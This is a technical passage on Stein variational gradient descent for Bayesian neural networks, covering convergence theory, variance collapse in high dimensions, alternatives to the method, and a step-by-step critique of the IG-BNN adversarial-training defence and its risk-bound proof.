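The repulsion vanishes when the bandwidth h is very small or very large. If h is tiny, no particle is close enough to influence another, and each one climbs its own gradient to a local peak of the posterior. If h is huge, the kernel is close to 1 and almost flat everywhere, so all the particles follow the same average gradient and the differences between them barely change.

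Liu and Wang set

h = med² / log n

where med is the median distance between pairs of particles. At that distance the kernel equals exp(−log n) = 1/n. A particle's own gradient has weight 1, and the other n − 1 particles have weights of about 1/n each, so together they count for roughly as much as the particle itself. The algorithm recomputes h as the particles move. In the two-particle example, the rule would start with h = 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44, and the pair would settle about 1.67 apart rather than 1.48.

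The derivation of SVGD does not require this rule of thumb. However, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) found in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that adapting the bandwidth during training worked better than tuning a single constant.

### From one particle to many

With a single particle, the kernel value is 1 and the repulsive term is zero, so SVGD is ordinary gradient ascent on log p, which finds one best estimate of the weights. Liu and Wang count this as an advantage because SVGD already works with one particle, while Monte Carlo methods need many samples to give good averages. Good accuracy with a handful of particles is therefore weak evidence that they represent the posterior, since even one particle can be accurate without representing it.

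Liu and Wang's tests were encouraging but small. In one, they started 100 particles around −10, with a target distribution that had peaks at −2 and 2. The particles reached both peaks, but getting to the farther one was easy because the density between the peaks is more than a third of that at the lower peak. In another test, they trained sets of 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, on ten regression datasets. SVGD had a lower test error than probabilistic backpropagation, an earlier Bayesian method, on nine of them. On the dataset of building energy use, SVGD's error was 1.37, compared with 1.73 for probabilistic backpropagation.

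Recent work on large models uses even fewer particles. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) applies SVGD to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, and varies the number of particles on a small reasoning dataset. Accuracy rose from 66.4% with one particle to 68.9% with two and 70.6% with eight. The calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 20.5% to 11.9% with four particles and did not improve after that. Training time rose from about half an hour to just over three hours. A deep ensemble would probably also improve with more networks.

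### What the convergence theorems guarantee

With infinitely many particles and very small steps, the derivation gives an exact law for the rate at which the distribution approaches its target:

d/dt KL(qₜ ‖ p) = −KSD²(qₜ, p)

The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the length of φ*. For kernels such as the Gaussian one above, it is zero only when q equals p. In the two-particle example, KSD² starts at 1.05, falls to 0.40 after one step, and ends at 0.12. KSD² would be 1 if both particles were at the peak.

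Since KL(q ‖ p) is never negative, the average of KSD² over a run of length T is at most the starting divergence divided by T. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Korba, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) proved a rate of this kind for the algorithm's discrete steps, still with infinitely many particles. Faster rates need more special conditions. For instance, *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) obtains polynomial rates for particular kernels on a torus, a space that wraps around at its edges, when the distribution starts near the target.

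The KSD can be small even when the particles fit each mode of the target well but are divided between the modes in the wrong proportions. If the target has two widely separated modes, the gradient of log p near either mode barely depends on that mode's share of the total probability. Information about the shares lies mainly in the region between the modes, where there are few particles.

The first result for a finite number of particles came much later, in Shi and Mackey's *A Finite-Particle Convergence Rate for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022). It covers targets whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's and whose log-probability gradient does not change too abruptly. For these, KSD shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(log log n), where n is the number of particles. This rate is extremely slow. Going from 100 particles to a million lowers the bound by only about a quarter.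 The proof compares the finite set with the infinite one, and the bound on the gap between them can grow double-exponentially over time, so the proof covers only a short run. Shi and Mackey suspected that the true rate was faster.

Banerjee and colleagues confirmed this with a different proof. They treat the positions of all n particles as one random object and track its divergence from n independent draws from the target. Up to a small correction, this divergence falls at n times the expected KSD². If C bounds the correction, which depends on the kernel and the curvature of log p, then

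average of E[KSD²] over time T ≤ (starting divergence)/(nT) + C/n

The starting divergence normally grows in proportion to n, so a run of length n brings the average KSD down to order 1/√n. Independent samples from the target achieve the same rate, so it probably can't be improved much.

These theorems give little assurance about neural networks. The bound scales roughly as d/√n for d weights and n particles, which is about 300,000 for a million weights and ten particles. It also applies to an average over the whole run, whereas a defence keeps only the final networks. The version for discrete steps needs about n² iterations when the target has exponential tails, and this number grows without limit as the tails approach Gaussian ones, so the theorem does not cover the usual Gaussian prior on the weights. The theorems also assume that log p is smooth and that the kernel is fixed in advance,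 but the median rule changes the kernel at every step.

Newer work improves some of these results. *Finite-Particle Rates for Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) proves convergence in a stronger measure than KSD, but for a modified algorithm. Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Korba (2026), in *Uniform-in-time Propagation-of-Chaos for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, show that the time averages of the finite and infinite systems stay close however long the algorithm runs. For general targets, their guarantee again improves only logarithmically with n, or more slowly. They recover the 1/√n rate for Gaussian targets with a simple kernel, and for some multimodal targets that a smooth change of coordinates turns into Gaussians. This rate applies only to a limited set of summary quantities, such as means and variances.

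### Other ways to approximate the posterior

SVGD differs from the alternatives mainly in what keeps the approximation from shrinking to a point:

| Method | How it moves | What keeps it spread out | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Each network follows its own gradient | Different starting weights | Local peaks |
| Fitted Gaussian | Gradient steps on a mean and a spread for each weight | The KL term in its objective | A Gaussian, usually around one mode |
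| Langevin sampling | Each network follows its own gradient plus random noise | The noise | The target, with long runs and small steps |
| SVGD | Each network follows a weighted average of gradients plus repulsion | The repulsive term | The target, with many particles and long runs, under the conditions above |

Fitting a Gaussian and running SVGD both minimise KL(q ‖ p). The Gaussian's shape limits its accuracy however long it trains, while SVGD has no fixed shape and can improve with more particles. But a fitted Gaussian can supply a new network for every prediction, whereas SVGD has only the n networks it trained.

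Langevin sampling is more closely related to SVGD. Its random noise spreads the particles as the term −∇ log q would, without the need to compute the density q. Each particle can run independently, but two runs from the same start give different results. SVGD replaces the noise with repulsion between particles, which makes the result deterministic once the starting points and data batches are fixed. Liu and Wang compared the two on a simple classifier with 54 input features and about 581,000 examples, using 100 particles for each. SVGD generally did best, with parallel Langevin runs second. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) reports that SVGD with added noise can outperform the deterministic version.

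*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under technical conditions, the probability that a network in a deep ensemble ends up at a given local minimum of the loss equals the share of random starts that lead there. If 90% of starts lead to a poor solution, about 90% of the ensemble ends up there, however little posterior probability that solution has. So in theory, even a deep ensemble with unlimited networks does not sample from the posterior.

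In practice, a convergence guarantee may make little difference. Wild and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with two methods that have one, the first using Langevin noise and the second using noise and a form of repulsion different from SVGD's. No method was consistently best on eight regression datasets. To see why, they ran 20 particles on a loss with 2,000 separate minima. Sixteen of the 20 settled alone in a minimum, and all three methods put the particles in almost the same places. Repulsion does little to particles that are already far apart, and noise only moves each one around within its own minimum. A large network's loss likewise has far more minima than an ensemble has members.

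D'Angelo and Fortuin compared SVGD itself with a deep ensemble on images that had not been attacked. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, both reached 91.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was slightly more accurate (85.6% against 85.1%) and gave better probabilities. Disagreement among its members was 1.67 times as high on unfamiliar images of house numbers as on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.57 times for SVGD. On this measure, the repulsive term did not produce more varied networks than independent training did.

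Averaging gradients may be part of the reason. D'Angelo and Fortuin warn that closeness in weight space can be a misleading measure of which networks' gradients are relevant to each other, especially when there are many weights and several modes. In their variant, each network uses only its own gradient, plus a rescaled repulsion from the other networks. This variant reached 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly ahead of both SVGD and the deep ensemble.

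## How well a few particles represent the posterior of a large network

Doan and colleagues chose SVGD to "faithfully capture the posterior distribution", including its many modes. Their defence uses ten particles, while VGG-16, the network they train on CIFAR-10, has roughly 15 million weights. No convergence theorem gives a useful guarantee at that size, so the claim depends on how SVGD behaves when there are far more weights than particles.

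Ten networks could be enough if they were independent draws from the exact posterior. Their average prediction would then be an unbiased estimate of the full Bayesian prediction, with an error that depends on the number of networks and how much their predictions differ, but not directly on the number of weights. The variance of each weight across the ten networks would also be right on average. But SVGD's particles are not independent draws, and in high dimensions they tend to lie much closer together than independent draws would, a problem known as variance collapse.

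### Variance collapse

Even a standard Gaussian, about the easiest target there is, shows the problem. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, took a target in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. They let d and the number of particles n grow together, with n smaller than d. Assuming that the final particles are only weakly correlated and have similar lengths, they showed that the variance settles at

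n / ((e − 1) d) ≈ 0.58 n/d

With half as many particles as dimensions, this is 0.29 instead of 1.

A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the particles are centred on zero and all the same distance D apart, as random points in high dimensions nearly are. Let κ be the kernel value between any two of them. The target's gradient at θⱼ is −θⱼ, and particle i gives its own gradient a weight of 1 and the others a weight of κ. The gradient terms then add up to −(1 − κ)θᵢ, a pull towards the peak, while the repulsive terms add up to (2nκ/h)θᵢ. They balance when

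h = 2nκ / (1 − κ)

If the bandwidth rule sets h = D², then κ = 1/e and D² = 2n/(e − 1), regardless of the number of dimensions d. Independent draws from the target would have D² ≈ 2d, and dividing the particles' D² by this value gives the formula above. For ten particles and 15 million weights, the variance is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. A network's posterior is not a standard Gaussian, so this number only indicates how severe the effect could be.

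Experiments show the same pattern at modest sizes. In 20 dimensions, *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) reports a variance of 0.35 for SVGD with a Gaussian kernel. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) ran 50, 100 and 200 particles for 6,000 steps, long enough to converge, and found that the smaller sets shrank almost to a point in high dimensions. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reports collapse with 20 particles, both in ordinary SVGD and in a variant that gradually strengthens the gradient term during the run.

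One explanation is that the repulsion between particles is too weak. *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) proves that, for particles with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, an upper bound on the repulsive force shrinks roughly as 1/√d. *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) concludes that in high dimensions SVGD is effectively gradient ascent on log p, as it is with a single particle.

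Ba and colleagues show that this explanation is incomplete. They compared SVGD with an idealised algorithm that has the same repulsive term but computes the gradient term as an average over the true target. The idealised algorithm's particles have the right variance, so the fault must involve SVGD's gradient term. That term is a very noisy estimate of the average, with a squared error that grows in proportion to d. It also uses the same particles at every step, so the errors never average out. In the calculation above, each particle's own gradient pulls it towards the peak, but that gradient would have negligible weight in an average over infinitely many particles.

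Removing either weakness prevents the collapse. Ba and colleagues got accurate variances with ten particles by drawing fresh ones at each step and moving them through all the earlier updates, but the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of steps. Estimating the gradient term from many more particles also worked, but the number required grows with d. Neither method is practical for a large network. *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions*, a later paper by Ba and Erdogdu (2022), derives the exact variance at convergence under a similar assumption, that the final particles are nearly at right angles to one another.

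High dimensions may slow convergence even with unlimited particles. For the idealised algorithm with infinitely many particles, *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* finds that the guaranteed rate of convergence gets exponentially worse as the dimension d grows, unless the target also becomes smoother. This assumes that the proven rate is the best possible, which is still a conjecture.

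### Repairs and what they cost

Several fixes for SVGD avoid comparing particles in all dimensions at once. Sliced SVGD projects the particles and their gradients onto single directions, and it recovered the correct variance in every Gaussian test, whatever the number of particles. Grassmann SVGD projects onto subspaces of a few dimensions. Message passing splits the target into small groups of variables, which works well if each variable interacts directly with only a few others, but the weights of a neural network have no obvious structure of this kind.

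Another option, used in *ELBOing Stein*, is to make each particle a distribution, such as a small Gaussian, and adjust its spread along with its position. A single such particle matches a Gaussian target exactly. This method is less flexible than SVGD in the shapes it can represent, but it captures the spread around each mode accurately.

*Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) moves the particles along a fixed path of distributions from the prior to the posterior. Used alone, Stein transport severely overestimates the variance, while SVGD severely underestimates it. Inserting about 20 SVGD steps between the transport steps gave a fairly accurate estimate. The paper also reports a satisfactory fit to a 50-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with 200 particles, or four per dimension. That ratio would be impractical for an image classifier.

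The simplest repair is to multiply the repulsive term by a constant c. *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* (Mac Donald, Sisson and Pathiraja, 2025) shows that, with infinitely many particles, the algorithm then has a fixed point at a distribution proportional to p^(1/c) instead of p. This is because strengthening the repulsion by c has the same effect, apart from the step size, as dividing the gradient of log p by c. For c above 1, the new target is flatter than p. If p is Gaussian, the new target's variance is c times that of p. The hope is that the wider target will offset the collapse.

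Stronger repulsion between the particles helps to some extent. Mac Donald and colleagues strengthened it by setting c = √d and repeated Liu and Wang's experiments on small regression networks with one hidden layer. For eight of the ten datasets, they could also draw 10,000 reference samples with a self-tuning form of HMC. The stronger repulsion brought the particles closer to those samples on seven of the eight. On the building energy dataset, the average variance of a weight rose from 0.065 to 0.154, and the test error fell from 1.53 to 1.16. The running time did not change, whereas the sliced version took much longer in their tests on Gaussian mixtures. But they chose c = √d by trial and have no theory yet for what c should be.

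These results are the most direct evidence about neural networks. Ordinary SVGD's approximation of the posterior is measurably too narrow on networks with only hundreds or thousands of weights, where an accurate sampler is available for comparison. No such sampler is available for VGG-16, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

### Distant weights, identical functions

All these repairs except the hybrid method below compare two networks by the distance between their weights. This distance is a poor guide to whether the networks behave differently.

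Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

f(x) = 3 · max(0, x) + 1 · max(0, −2x)

The network's weights are (1, −2) going into the hidden units and (3, 1) coming out. If we swap the two units, the weights become (−2, 1) and (1, 3). The output is the same for every x, but the new weight vector is √26 ≈ 5.1 away from the old one. A layer with 512 units has 512! orderings, which is more than 10¹¹⁶⁶, and they all give the same function. Most of these copies are about as far from each other as independently initialised networks are.

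The posterior has a mode for each reordering of a good network's hidden units, provided the prior treats all units alike. SVGD could therefore place its ten particles in ten distant modes and end up with ten copies of one classifier. Their average prediction would be no better than a single network's, and any perturbation that fooled one would fool them all. Training is unlikely to produce exact copies, but the repulsive term does nothing to discourage near copies, because it depends only on the weights.

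Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) concede in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)* that their version of SVGD, which needs fewer computational resources, may miss some modes. They justify this by citing a conjecture that the modes of a network's posterior may be permutations of one another and functionally equivalent. If the conjecture is right, it also weakens the original case for SVGD, because covering several modes adds little when they all represent the same function.

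The obvious alternative is to compare outputs. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* uses a kernel of the form

k(fᵢ, fⱼ) = exp( −(1/B) Σ_b ‖fᵢ(x_b) − fⱼ(x_b)‖² )

where x₁, …, x_B is a batch of inputs and fᵢ(x) is the output of network i. Reordered copies now have a distance of zero. The choice of inputs matters, because two networks that both fit the training images almost perfectly will look alike on them even if they differ elsewhere.

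If this kernel were used in both parts of the SVGD update, two networks with similar outputs but very different weights would share gradients, even though a gradient computed for one set of weights may be useless for the other. The hybrid method therefore uses distance between weights to decide which gradients to share, and distance between outputs for the repulsion. In tests on synthetic data, with HMC as the reference, the methods with output-based kernels came close to the true posterior. Ordinary SVGD and deep ensembles underestimated uncertainty, for instance far from the training data.

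This again gives up the convergence guarantee. Mac Donald and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the target is not a fixed point of a method with two different kernels, even with infinitely many particles. For a defence this may be worthwhile, since varied predictions are probably more useful than an accurate distribution over weights.

### The bandwidth and temperature in the image defence

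Doan and colleagues use the ordinary kernel on weights, but with different settings from Liu and Wang's. The calculations below are original to this reference and use the settings in their paper.

They write the kernel as

k(θ, θ′) = exp( −‖θ − θ′‖² / (2h²) )

and set h to the median distance between particles. If all ten particles are the same distance apart, that distance is also the median, so every kernel value between two different particles is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. A network's own gradient has a weight of 1, and the other nine have a total weight of 9 × 0.61 ≈ 5.46. The others therefore supply 5.46/6.46, or about 85%, of the gradient weight on each network. Under Liu and Wang's rule, each kernel value would be 1/10 and the share would be 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

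If gⱼ is the loss gradient of network j, the gradient part of the update for network i is

−( 0.39 gᵢ + 0.61 Σⱼ gⱼ )

with the sum running over all ten networks. The second part is identical for every network. This sharing makes sense if the networks are near each other in the same region of weight space, where a direction that helps one should help the rest. It makes much less sense for networks that started from unrelated random weights, since unit 7 in one network need not have anything to do with unit 7 in another. If the ten gradients are unrelated and equally long, the combined contribution from the other nine is 0.61 × √9 ≈ 1.8 times as long as the network's own gradient, and amounts to noise. Under Liu and Wang's rule it would be 0.3 times as long.

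The strength of the repulsion also matters. Doan and colleagues multiply the repulsive term by γ/n = 0.001, with γ = 0.01 and n = 10. For N training images, the log posterior is −N times the mean loss plus the log prior, up to a constant. SVGD that targets this exact posterior gives the repulsive term a weight of 1. Dividing the whole update by N gives the gradient of the mean loss a weight of 1 and the repulsion a weight of 1/N.

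| Dataset | Training images N | Exact weight 1/N | Weight used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 50 |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 5 |

The repulsion is 50 times too strong on CIFAR-10 and 5 times too strong on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. By Mac Donald and colleagues' result, the algorithm therefore targets the posterior raised to the power 1/50 or 1/5, which is a flattened posterior with a temperature of 50 or 5. In both cases the data carry only as much weight as 1,000 images would. The printed update also has no prior term, so the prior is flat unless the training code adds a penalty on large weights.

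This calculation assumes that the code averages the loss over images, as is usual and as the paper's formulas suggest. If the code instead summed the loss over each batch of 128 images, the exact weight on CIFAR-10 would be 128/50,000 ≈ 0.0026, and the repulsion would be too weak.

The ten particles can be too close together even when the target is flattened. In the Gaussian example, multiplying the repulsion by 50 multiplies the final variance by 50, but with ten particles and 15 million weights the variance is still tens of thousands of times too small. The particles probably don't contract this much in a real network, because the loss is nearly flat in many directions. Nothing pulls the particles together along those directions, so they stay roughly where they started.

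The repulsion does little to change that. With these settings, the total push on each network is about 0.004/D long, where D is the distance between networks. Standard random starting weights put two VGG-16 networks about 100 apart, which makes the push about 0.00004. It can outweigh the gradient of the mean loss only where that gradient is almost zero, so most of the distance between the trained networks probably comes from their different starting weights, as in a deep ensemble.

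### SVGD against deep ensembles without attacks

In the largest direct comparison, Doan, Shamsi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and compared five networks trained with SVGD to a deep ensemble of five. The datasets included CAMELYON17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and DomainNet (images in styles from photographs to sketches). Lower calibration error is better.

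| Dataset | Accuracy: one network | Accuracy: deep ensemble | Accuracy: SVGD | Calibration error: deep ensemble | Calibration error: SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.86% | 97.26% | 97.56% | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.14% | 86.65% | 87.03% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| CAMELYON17 | 90.25% | 93.29% | 93.98% | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| DomainNet | 69.75% | 82.96% | 83.66% | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.87% | 78.93% | 79.36% | – | – |

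SVGD is more accurate than the deep ensemble on all five datasets, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap on the four datasets that have them. Most of the improvement over a single network comes from averaging, since the deep ensemble achieves between 57% (on CIFAR-10) and 95% (on DomainNet) of SVGD's gain. SVGD has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, where its accuracy averages 86.8% against 84.6%.

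The calibration results also favour SVGD, especially on CIFAR-10, but good calibration doesn't require repulsion. Networks trained with Langevin noise had a calibration error of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, close to SVGD's, and 4.6 on DomainNet, slightly lower than SVGD's.

SVGD's advantage here may come partly from starting all the CLIP networks from the same pretrained weights. The networks probably stayed close enough together for shared gradients to be useful, and a deep ensemble loses its main source of variety when its members start from the same weights. Networks that start from separate random weights already differ without any repulsion, and sharing gradients between them may do some harm.

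If the ten networks of the image defence start from separate random weights, the small gains on CLIP may not carry over to them. Deep ensembles also remain a standard baseline for newer Bayesian methods. For example, Toure and Stephens (2026) count it as a success in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* that their method performs competitively with a deep ensemble of five networks while using up to 15 times fewer parameters.

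## Training the particles against an attacker, and the proof offered for it

Doan and colleagues call their method IG-BNN, short for Information Gain-BNN. For each batch of training images, the algorithm attacks the images, scores ten networks on the attacked images, and updates all ten sets of weights. The score combines the usual loss with a new penalty that grows when an attack changes how much the networks disagree. The paper's title says the method "provably bounds risk", based on a theorem presented with the method.

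### One pass through the algorithm

The attack comes first. The attacked image x_adv starts as a copy of the clean image, without the random starting point that PGD normally uses. The algorithm then repeats one step ten times:

x_adv ← Π( x_adv + α · sign( (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θⱼ, x_adv, y) ) )

This is PGD with the single network's gradient replaced by the average over all n = 10 particles. Doan and colleagues call it EoT-PGD, after expectation over transformation, an existing technique for attacking models that behave randomly. Ten steps of size α = 2/255 can cover 20/255, which is 2.5 times the budget of 8/255, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region and still have steps left to change direction. For each batch, training computes 100 gradients per image, one per step for each of the ten networks, before updating any weights.

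All ten networks then train on the same attacked image. Networks with steep gradients influence the average more than those with flat gradients, which is a weakness when the same attack is also used for testing.

Next, the algorithm computes a loss for the whole set of particles Θ:

L_IG(Θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(θⱼ, x_adv, y) + λ · | IG(x) − IG(x_adv) |

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, averaged over the networks. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. IG(x) is the information gain, a measure of how much the networks' predictions for input x differ.

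The last step is the SVGD update, which moves each particle i by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − τ Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇_{θⱼ} L_IG(Θ) − (γ/n) ∇_{θⱼ} k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

This is Liu and Wang's update with the signs reversed, because it is written for a loss instead of a log probability, and with the repulsive term scaled by γ/n.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Particles n | 10 |
| Attack steps in training | 10 |
| Attack step size α | 2/255 |
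| Attack budget in training | 8/255 |
| Repulsion weight γ | 0.01 |
| Penalty weight λ, CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Penalty weight λ, STL-10 | 20 |

Doan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes the same work and explains some of these choices. Doan tried several values of λ and kept those that best balanced accuracy and robustness. Doan used ten particles to limit training time, but would have preferred more. The only reason the thesis gives for setting γ to 0.01 is that this value pushes the particles apart.

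The printed formulas leave some doubt about how strong the repulsion is. When Doan and colleagues first write the update, without the penalty, each network's loss gradient has a coefficient of 1. The full loss L_IG averages over the ten networks, so its gradient with respect to one network's weights contains only a tenth of that network's loss gradient, while the repulsive term stays the same. The temperatures calculated earlier, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for STL-10, assume a coefficient of 1. If the code follows the formula for L_IG literally, they become 500 and 50.

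### What information gain measures

The definition is

IG(x) = H[ (1/n) Σⱼ p(· | x, θⱼ) ] − (1/n) Σⱼ H[ p(· | x, θⱼ) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose there are two classes, and one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) while another predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Each network's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.33 nats. The information gain is the difference, 0.37 nats. If both networks predict (0.9, 0.1), the average has the same entropy as each prediction, so the information gain is 0. It is also 0 if both predict (0.5, 0.5), because the information gain measures only disagreement between the networks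 and excludes uncertainty they share.

The name "information gain" comes from a second interpretation of the same number. Before we see the label, the two networks are equally plausible. If the label is the first class, Bayes' rule raises the first network's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The entropy of the choice between the networks falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, again a drop of 0.37. So information gain is how much we expect to learn about the weights from a label for x. It averages over the possible labels using the networks' predicted probabilities, so it does not depend on the correct label, although the paper writes it as IG(x, y; Θ).

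This formula is correct, but the paper's derivation of it contains a slip that leads to an unnecessary assumption. The derivation replaces p(D | θ)p(θ) with p(θ | D) but keeps a factor of 1/p(D), which should disappear at that step because p(D | θ)p(θ)/p(D) = p(θ | D) by Bayes' rule. Several lines later, it removes the factor by assuming that p(D) and p(D_adv) are approximately equal constants.

### What the penalty rewards

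Doan and colleagues conjecture that a robust network gains the same information from an image as from its attacked version, because it ignores the perturbation and uses only the informative content. They express this as a constraint that the average information gain be equal on clean and attacked data, and turn the constraint into the penalty. As printed, the penalty is stricter than the constraint because it compares each image with its own attacked version, whereas the averages can be equal even if the gains for individual images differ.

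Equal information gain is not the same thing as robustness, though. Take two networks that both predict (0.9, 0.1) for a clean image whose correct label is the first class:

| Attacked predictions | Outcome of the attack | IG clean | IG attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | Fools neither network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Fools one network | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
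| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) | Fools both networks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty applies when an attack fools only one of the two networks and is zero when it fools both or neither, so only the cross-entropy term distinguishes complete success from complete failure. The penalty can easily be the larger part of the loss. In the middle row, the cross-entropy loss averages 1.20, while the penalty is 1.84 with λ = 5 and 7.36 with λ = 20.

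Its gradient shows what it does to the networks. If pⱼ(c) is network j's probability for class c and p̄(c) is the average over the networks, then raising pⱼ(c) changes the information gain at the rate

(1/n) · log( pⱼ(c) / p̄(c) )

When the networks disagree more on the attacked image than on the clean one, the penalty reduces the disagreement by moving each network's prediction on the attacked image toward the group's average, regardless of the correct label.

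Suppose ten networks agree on a clean image, but under attack nine of them give the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the last gives it 0.9. The average is 0.18. With λ = 5, the penalty pulls the one correct network toward the wrong answer about 17 times as strongly as the cross-entropy loss pulls it toward the correct one. For the nine mistaken networks, both terms point toward the correct answer, and the cross-entropy is about three times as strong. So the penalty draws the networks together, and the cross-entropy has to determine where they end up. This may work well in practice, but it fits awkwardly with the argument for SVGD, which is that networks with different weaknesses are harder to fool together.

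The networks can also close the gap by disagreeing more on clean images. The printed loss does not directly discourage this, because clean images enter training only through the penalty and no term rewards correct answers on them.

The attacker raises only the average cross-entropy, and the learner then lowers the cross-entropy plus the penalty. Danskin's theorem justified holding the attacked image fixed during the weight update, but it requires the attacker and the learner to use the same loss, so it doesn't cover the penalty.

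### Why the penalty needs repulsion

If all ten particles coincide, they make identical predictions for every input. The information gain is then 0 on both clean and attacked images, so the penalty is also 0, however fragile the networks are. Doan and colleagues call this the trivial solution and argue that the penalty therefore works only with an inference method that encourages diversity, such as SVGD.

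The repulsive term keeps the particles from coinciding exactly. The median bandwidth shrinks as the particles move closer together, so the repulsion grows roughly as one over the distance, and ten networks that start apart cannot easily merge.

But the penalty depends on predictions, and networks with different weights can make the same predictions. If one network predicts (0.90, 0.10) and another predicts (0.88, 0.12), the information gain is only about 0.0005 nats. It is exactly 0 for two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. The repulsion therefore keeps the weights away from the trivial solution, but not the predictions. An output-based kernel would keep the predictions apart more directly.

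With the penalty, SVGD also no longer has the fixed target that its convergence theorems assume. A single network always has an information gain of 0, so the constraint applies only to the set of networks as a whole. The gradient for one particle therefore depends on where the other nine are, even if the attacked images stay fixed, and it is not the gradient of any fixed log p(θ). Doan and colleagues describe the result as a posterior in a constrained space, where robust particles are easier to find, but no individual set of weights can satisfy or violate the constraint.

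### The part of the proof that holds

The theorem concerns the difference between two risks. The risk R is the probability of a wrong label on clean images, and R_adv is the same probability on attacked images:

R = E[ 1 − p(y | x, θ) ] and R_adv = E[ 1 − p(y | x_adv, θ) ]

Both averages are taken over the images and the networks. The paper's main text uses the probability of a correct label, which gives the same absolute difference. The definitions and the proof are about one set of networks evaluated on two sets of inputs, although the theorem's wording suggests two classifiers, one trained on clean data and one on attacked data.

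The check that follows is original to this reference. It works through the proof in the paper's appendix one step at a time.

For one image and one network, let p be the predicted probabilities for the clean image and q those for the attacked image. The attack changes the risk by |p_y − q_y|, where y is the correct label.

The first step draws one label at random from p and another from q. If exactly one of them is wrong, the two labels must differ. The change in risk is therefore at most the probability that they differ:

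|p_y − q_y| ≤ 1 − Σ_c p_c q_c

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Here this means that log Σ_c p_c q_c ≥ Σ_c p_c log q_c. The right-hand side is −H(p, q), where H(p, q) is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, so

1 − Σ_c p_c q_c ≤ 1 − exp( −H(p, q) )

The third step averages over the networks. The function 1 − exp(−z) bends downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average z. Averaging over the images as well gives

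|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E_x[ exp( −E_θ[ H(p, q) ] ) ]

Each step is correct, so the gap between the two risks does have a bound in terms of cross-entropy. Doan proves the same bound in the thesis's malware chapter, which covers the same method as *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* by Doan, Yang and colleagues.

The bound is loose, however. If a network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for both the clean and the attacked image, the true gap is 0, but the first step gives 0.18 and the second raises this to 0.28. This happens because the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is its entropy, so the bound counts ordinary uncertainty as vulnerability. For a network that predicts (0.99, 0.01) for both images, the bound is still 0.05. For one that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, it is 0.9, although no attack can change that network's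 output.

That last network has a risk of 90% on both clean and attacked images, so it is a poor classifier even though the gap is zero. The theorem limits how much worse a classifier gets under attack, which is useful only if the classifier does well on clean images.

### How much the valid bound promises

The three steps hold for any two inputs and any collection of networks, including a single network with no adversarial training. Doan and colleagues list one major assumption, that the clean and attacked data have similar distributions, but the proof never uses it. The proof also doesn't use the prior, the posterior, SVGD or the repulsive term. The bound applies equally to a set of SVGD particles and an ordinary ensemble, so it can't explain why the particles should be more robust.

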